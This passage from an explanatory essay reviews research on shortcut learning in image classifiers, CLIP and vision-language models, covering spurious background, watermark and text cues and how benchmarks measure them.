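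Some of the errors look like familiar shortcuts. ViT-3B gave the label "dishwasher" to a picture without one, and 8 of the 10 most similar ImageNet training images showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. It also labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors a shovel, and all 10 of the most similar training images showed upright shovels outdoors. Pretraining on three billion images did not prevent either mistake, although nobody altered the pictures to test whether the surroundings caused them. The panel's category is also broad, since it includes wrong answers that resemble nothing in the picture.

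More importantly, a list of errors leaves out the Clever Hans effect in its original sense, a correct answer reached through a shortcut. If the model recognises a hummingbird by its feeder, the answer counts as correct and the panel never reviews it. The 0.26% is therefore the share of ordinary test images on which a shortcut visibly failed, and the share on which the model used one could be much higher.

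Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, replaced the panel with a program and applied it to 962 models. The program looks for pairs of classes that often appear together in one picture, such as a ski mask and skis. If only one of the pair is in the picture and the model predicts the other, the program counts the error as spurious, unless a milder explanation fits. As accuracy rose, the spurious share of errors stayed roughly constant for living things but increased for man-made objects, to as much as 15% in the best models.

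Shortcut errors can become less frequent even as they make up a larger share of all errors. If a model misclassifies 10% of images and 8% of those errors come from shortcuts, it makes shortcut errors on 0.8% of images. A better model that misclassifies 3% of images, with 15% of those errors coming from shortcuts, makes them on 0.45%. On that reading, shortcut errors fall as models improve, but more slowly than other errors.

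However, the program is a crude detector. The panel attributed 52 of ViT-3B's errors to spurious cues, and the program put only 7 of these in that category. It put 31 errors there in total, but the panel attributed the other 24 to different causes. The program can also detect a cue only if the cue goes with another ImageNet class in the picture, so it misses watermarks and stretches of water. The upward trend for man-made objects is therefore suggestive at best.

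Peychev and colleagues also counted the errors that no category explained, including 23 of the 52 that the panel had classed as spurious. Among equally accurate models, those pretrained on larger datasets had a smaller share of unexplained errors, while the number of parameters made little difference.

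## Models trained without class labels

Networks trained without class labels still use shortcuts, and so do networks trained on billions of images, although the shortcuts are not always the same ones that classifiers trained on labels use. So neither class labels nor a shortage of images can be the whole cause of shortcuts.

Some of these networks learn from images alone, while others, such as CLIP, learn to match images with captions. A caption that names the object is close to a label, so image-only networks are the stricter test. Sorting pictures into classes still requires training a classifier on the network's output or, with CLIP, comparing each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo". A cue could enter at that step, so it helps to examine the network itself first.

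### Explaining why two pictures count as similar

Without a classifier there is no class score to trace back to the pixels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, explained the similarity between two images instead. A network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, and the similarity of two images is

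$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x').$$

Their method, BiLRP, uses relevance propagation to divide each $\Phi_k$ among the patches of its image. If patch $p$ of the first image receives $R^{(k)}_p$ and patch $q$ of the second receives $R'^{(k)}_q$, the pair contributes

$$R_{pq} = \sum_k R^{(k)}_p\, R'^{(k)}_q$$

to the similarity. Suppose the list has only one number. It is 3 for one truck photograph, with 2 from a logo and 1 from the wheels, and 2 for another, all from a logo. The similarity is then 6, and 4 of that comes from the two logos.

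The researchers examined four ResNet-50 networks trained without class labels. Two of them, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were trained on images alone to produce similar lists of numbers for two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture. The other two were CLIP and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical scans and their captions.

### X-rays, trucks and fish

The medical task was to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 scans without COVID-19 from one source with 535 scans from another, some with COVID-19 and some without, as a hospital might have done early in the pandemic. A classifier on top of PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy. It classified every test scan from the first source correctly, but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy test scans from the second (10 of only 25). BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID-19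 scans were similar mainly because of text printed on them.

For ordinary photographs, the researchers trained classifiers to separate eight ImageNet classes of truck and 16 of fish. CLIP represented images of garbage trucks as similar because of the watermark in the corner, which heatmaps of VGG-16 had also highlighted. SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself. In the fish pictures, all three networks responded to the person holding the fish, CLIP mostly to the face and the others to the body. The table shows what happened when every truck picture carried the watermark, and when every fish picture included a person and the classes were rebalanced.

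| ResNet-50 trained with | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (CLIP) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| Images alone (SimCLR) | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Images alone (Barlow Twins) | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| ImageNet labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is convincing because "garbage truck" accounted for 55% of CLIP's errors on the pictures with logos, compared with less than 15% for the other networks.

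The fish result is less clear, because accuracy also fell on fish photographs without people, to 78.4% for SimCLR and 81.9% for the network trained on labels. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without them (75.6% against 81.1%). The errors are better evidence, since more than 70% of those made by SimCLR and Barlow Twins fell into the six classes whose photographs most often show people, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

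The researchers tried to repair CLIP by deleting the filters that responded most to text in an early layer. Deleting five raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% without lowering ordinary accuracy. Deleting 20 lowered both scores to 81.2%.

### Missed defects in factory photographs

Industrial inspection also often works without labels, because defects are rare and varied. A program scores how much each new product photograph differs from photographs of flawless products, and raises an alarm if the difference is large. One simple program, which compares pixels directly, had an F1 score (a measure lowered by both missed defects and false alarms) of 0.92 on five kinds of product. Kauffmann and colleagues traced its difference scores to both pixels and spatial frequencies, and found that part of each score came from fine detail in irrelevant places, such as single toothbrush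 hairs.

The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out this fine detail. Although the pictures had improved, the pixel program missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. The score of PatchCore, which uses features from a pretrained deep network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring every picture first brought the scores with the new method to 0.93 and 0.96. Only the PatchCore result is relevant to the question of scale, because the pixel program is not a large neural network, and that result may also reflect PatchCore's own method of comparing features.

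### How a flaw spreads from a shared model

The X-ray classifier scores a scan $x$ by its similarity to the training scans $x_i$,

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \Phi(x)^{\top}\Phi(x_i) + \theta,$$

where the $\alpha_i$ and $\theta$ are learned numbers. If printed text makes two scans similar, the text also affects the score. Anyone who builds a classifier for another disease on PubMedCLIP starts from the same similarities. PubMedCLIP in turn got its sensitivity to text from CLIP, according to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' institute in Berlin. It describes widely shared models as a "single point of failure".

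The inherited sensitivity need not become a shortcut in a new task. Using the logo helped the truck classifier because many of its garbage truck photographs carried one. If text were equally common in all classes, training would give it little weight. The new model therefore inherits a feature that makes a certain shortcut easy to learn. This also applies to networks pretrained on labels, such as the hashtag-trained networks that still responded to the carton watermark when researchers trained only a new last layer.

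Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the shared model, because otherwise every user has to find and fix the same flaw. But a feature that misleads a model in one task may be needed in another. For example, a version of CLIP that ignored text would be a poor starting point for reading road signs.

### Polar bears on grass

Most tests of unusual backgrounds come from ImageNet, so they may miss the shortcuts of models trained on other data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test around CLIP. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, and labelled each by its background. For each animal, they compared one CLIP model's accuracy on its best and worst backgrounds, and kept the animal if the gap was more than 5 percentage points. The test, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs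 of 45 classes. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

Wang and colleagues made a second version in the same way, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds. The table shows how many points of accuracy each network lost from the easy to the hard backgrounds.

| Network | Training data | Loss, test built with CLIP | Loss, test built with ResNet-50 |
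|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the first test) | 400 million captioned images | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million captioned images | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2 billion captioned images | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million captioned images | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion captioned images | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1 billion captioned images, filtered | 9.4 | 11.8 |
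| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 2 billion captioned images | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 (chose the second test) | ImageNet labels | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 7.7 | 12.7 |

On the first test, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost half as much accuracy as the CLIP versions of about the same size. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that CLIP models do not always generalise better than ImageNet models. On the second test, the ImageNet-trained model lost 18.4 points, more than one of the two CLIP versions and less than the other. Each test is hardest on models that resemble the one used to choose its photographs, and Spurious ImageNet has the same problem. All the models lost accuracy on both tests, and together the results give little reason to think that either kind of training makes a network depend less on backgrounds in general.

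Some of that loss has nothing to do with backgrounds. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals and put them on plain grey. The gap between easy and hard photographs should have vanished if backgrounds were the only problem, but for a CLIP ViT-L/14 it shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. With another way of masking the background, in a modified CLIP, it shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* also found that a gap remained in a smaller CLIP model, at about 13 points for the animal alone compared with 15.5 for the whole picture.

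The hard photographs are apparently harder for reasons besides their backgrounds. For example, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree may be half hidden. The published gaps therefore overstate the effect of backgrounds, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

### Larger models or more captions

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models reduce the loss but that more data alone does not. Among models trained on 2 billion images, the loss on the first test falls from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion images lowers the loss by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Filtering the data for quality appears to help more than adding images.

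The benefit of model size depends on the measure. Hard backgrounds raised ViT-B/16's error rate from 26.8% to 46.8% and ViT-bigG/14's from 12.4% to 23.0%, a factor of about 1.8 in both cases. However, larger models had higher effective robustness in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

A much larger comparison from July 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models trained on captions, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and 13 million to 12.8 billion training images. They gave the models no further training and measured worst-group accuracy on CelebA hair colour and on UrbanCars, which has two misleading cues. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that ranking the models by size or amount of training data gives the same order as ranking them by score.

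| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The models in these correlations differ in many ways, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. On average, larger versions scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so it is safer to conclude that size had no dependable effect there than that it did harm.

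The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In CounterAnimal, a model must choose an animal's class from 1,000 options, so better recognition of animals raises the score on hard backgrounds even if the model relies on the background just as much. In UrbanCars, a model only has to classify a car as a city or country type, so knowing more kinds of object helps less.

Wang and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger version of the same web collection, while the 194 models were trained on 24 collections that differ in source and filtering as well as size. Part of the correlation with the number of images may therefore reflect better data. Sarridis and colleagues report an average of 78.7% on UrbanCars for models trained on a filtered collection of 2 billion images, and 54.1% for an unfiltered one of 2.5 billion. They attribute the whole difference to filtering, which is too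 strong a claim because the averages cover different models. Still, both studies found that the choice of images mattered, which fits the earlier results on variety of data.

ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, which ranged from 31% to 86% among models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet.

### Questions that fooled GPT-4o

Large vision-language models can rely on shortcuts that involve actions or weather as well as objects. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious cues in real mistakes instead of guessing at them. OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrongly. It then flagged the errors that a spurious cue might explain, and people checked its proposals, which left 194 cases. In one, GPT-4o took a person walking with ski poles to be skiing.

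For each case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the case if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse with the cue. The 124 cases they kept are about 0.2% of the original questions. This figure does not estimate prevalence, because the filters were strict and the search excluded correct answers.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. On the original pictures, the best model scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On the generated pictures with the cue, the best was OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions. The questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes, and pictures that mislead one model often mislead others, which makes scores below chance less surprising. The generated pictures are somewhat better evidence, though there too the researchers kept only cases where the cue hurt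 some model.

Fine-tuning seemed to help a great deal. Yang and colleagues trained two models on generated pictures for some of the cues and tested them on cases with other cues. Llama 3.2's score rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 35.2% to 78.4%. But on ordinary questions, Llama fell from 73.4% to 56.8% and Qwen from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that the models learned to avoid shortcuts in general, including some they need for ordinary questions.

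Part of this result may come from the position of the correct answers. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that option B is correct for more than 60% of the SpuriVerse questions. A model that learned to prefer B would improve on new cues and get worse on ordinary questions, as observed. Preferring B would itself be a Clever Hans strategy. Always answering B would not reach 80%, so the models probably learned something else too.

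Ye and colleagues shuffled the answer options and trained Qwen2.5-VL on 641 other questions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on SpuriVerse from 37.5% to 34.8%. Accuracy rose to 53.8% when a separate language model, which never received the picture, sent the vision model simple factual questions and had to base its answer on the replies.

The SpuriVerse scores cover models up to early 2025. Newer models still show the problem on other tests, as Qwen3.5 (2026) did in the SpurLens experiments. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that newer models can be more susceptible to misleading context than older ones. It attributes this to their larger training collections, although the models also differ in many other ways. *SPELUNKA* (2026) automates the search for unexpected associations of this kind.

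### What class labels add and what they suppress

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that shortcuts in these models come less from the data than from the training method. Their explanation for SimCLR and Barlow Twins is plausible. Two random crops of a fishing photograph often both include the person in the middle, so the model can match them by the person alone. A watermark in the corner often falls outside the crop, so it is of little use for matching.

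CLIP's behaviour also depends on its training data. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, found that about half the images in a collection of 2 billion contain text, and that about 30% of caption words also appear in the picture. Training a model to match such images with their captions therefore rewards it for reading the text. The same method would reward reading much less if the captions never repeated the printed words.

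A direct test of the effect of labels should keep the images fixed and change only the training method. Wang and colleagues did this with coloured digits. In one two-class setting with a strong colour cue, models trained on labels and models trained with CLIP's method of matching images to captions both had 50.1% accuracy when the colours were reversed. This similarity comes partly from the assumption of perfect captions that list the digit and the colour, which makes matching almost the same task as classification. When they fine-tuned CLIP on photographed objects with coloured backgrounds, training on captions gave no clear advantage over training on labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

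Networks can therefore learn shortcuts without class labels, but labels influence which ones they learn. Networks can rely on backgrounds whether they are trained with labels or captions. The carton watermark also misleads CLIP, though less than it misleads networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone. CLIP's broad sensitivity to printed text and faces is largely new, and networks trained on captions are also among the most sensitive to image compression.

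Training with labels can also reduce a network's reliance on a cue. Anglers are photographed holding many kinds of fish, so a network that has to tell a coho from a tench needs features of the fish. The ResNet-50 trained on labels had these features, and its heatmaps lay mostly on the fish. Networks trained on images alone don't have to tell the species apart, but in one of them, DINO, patches outside the object had less relative influence than in a network trained on labels.
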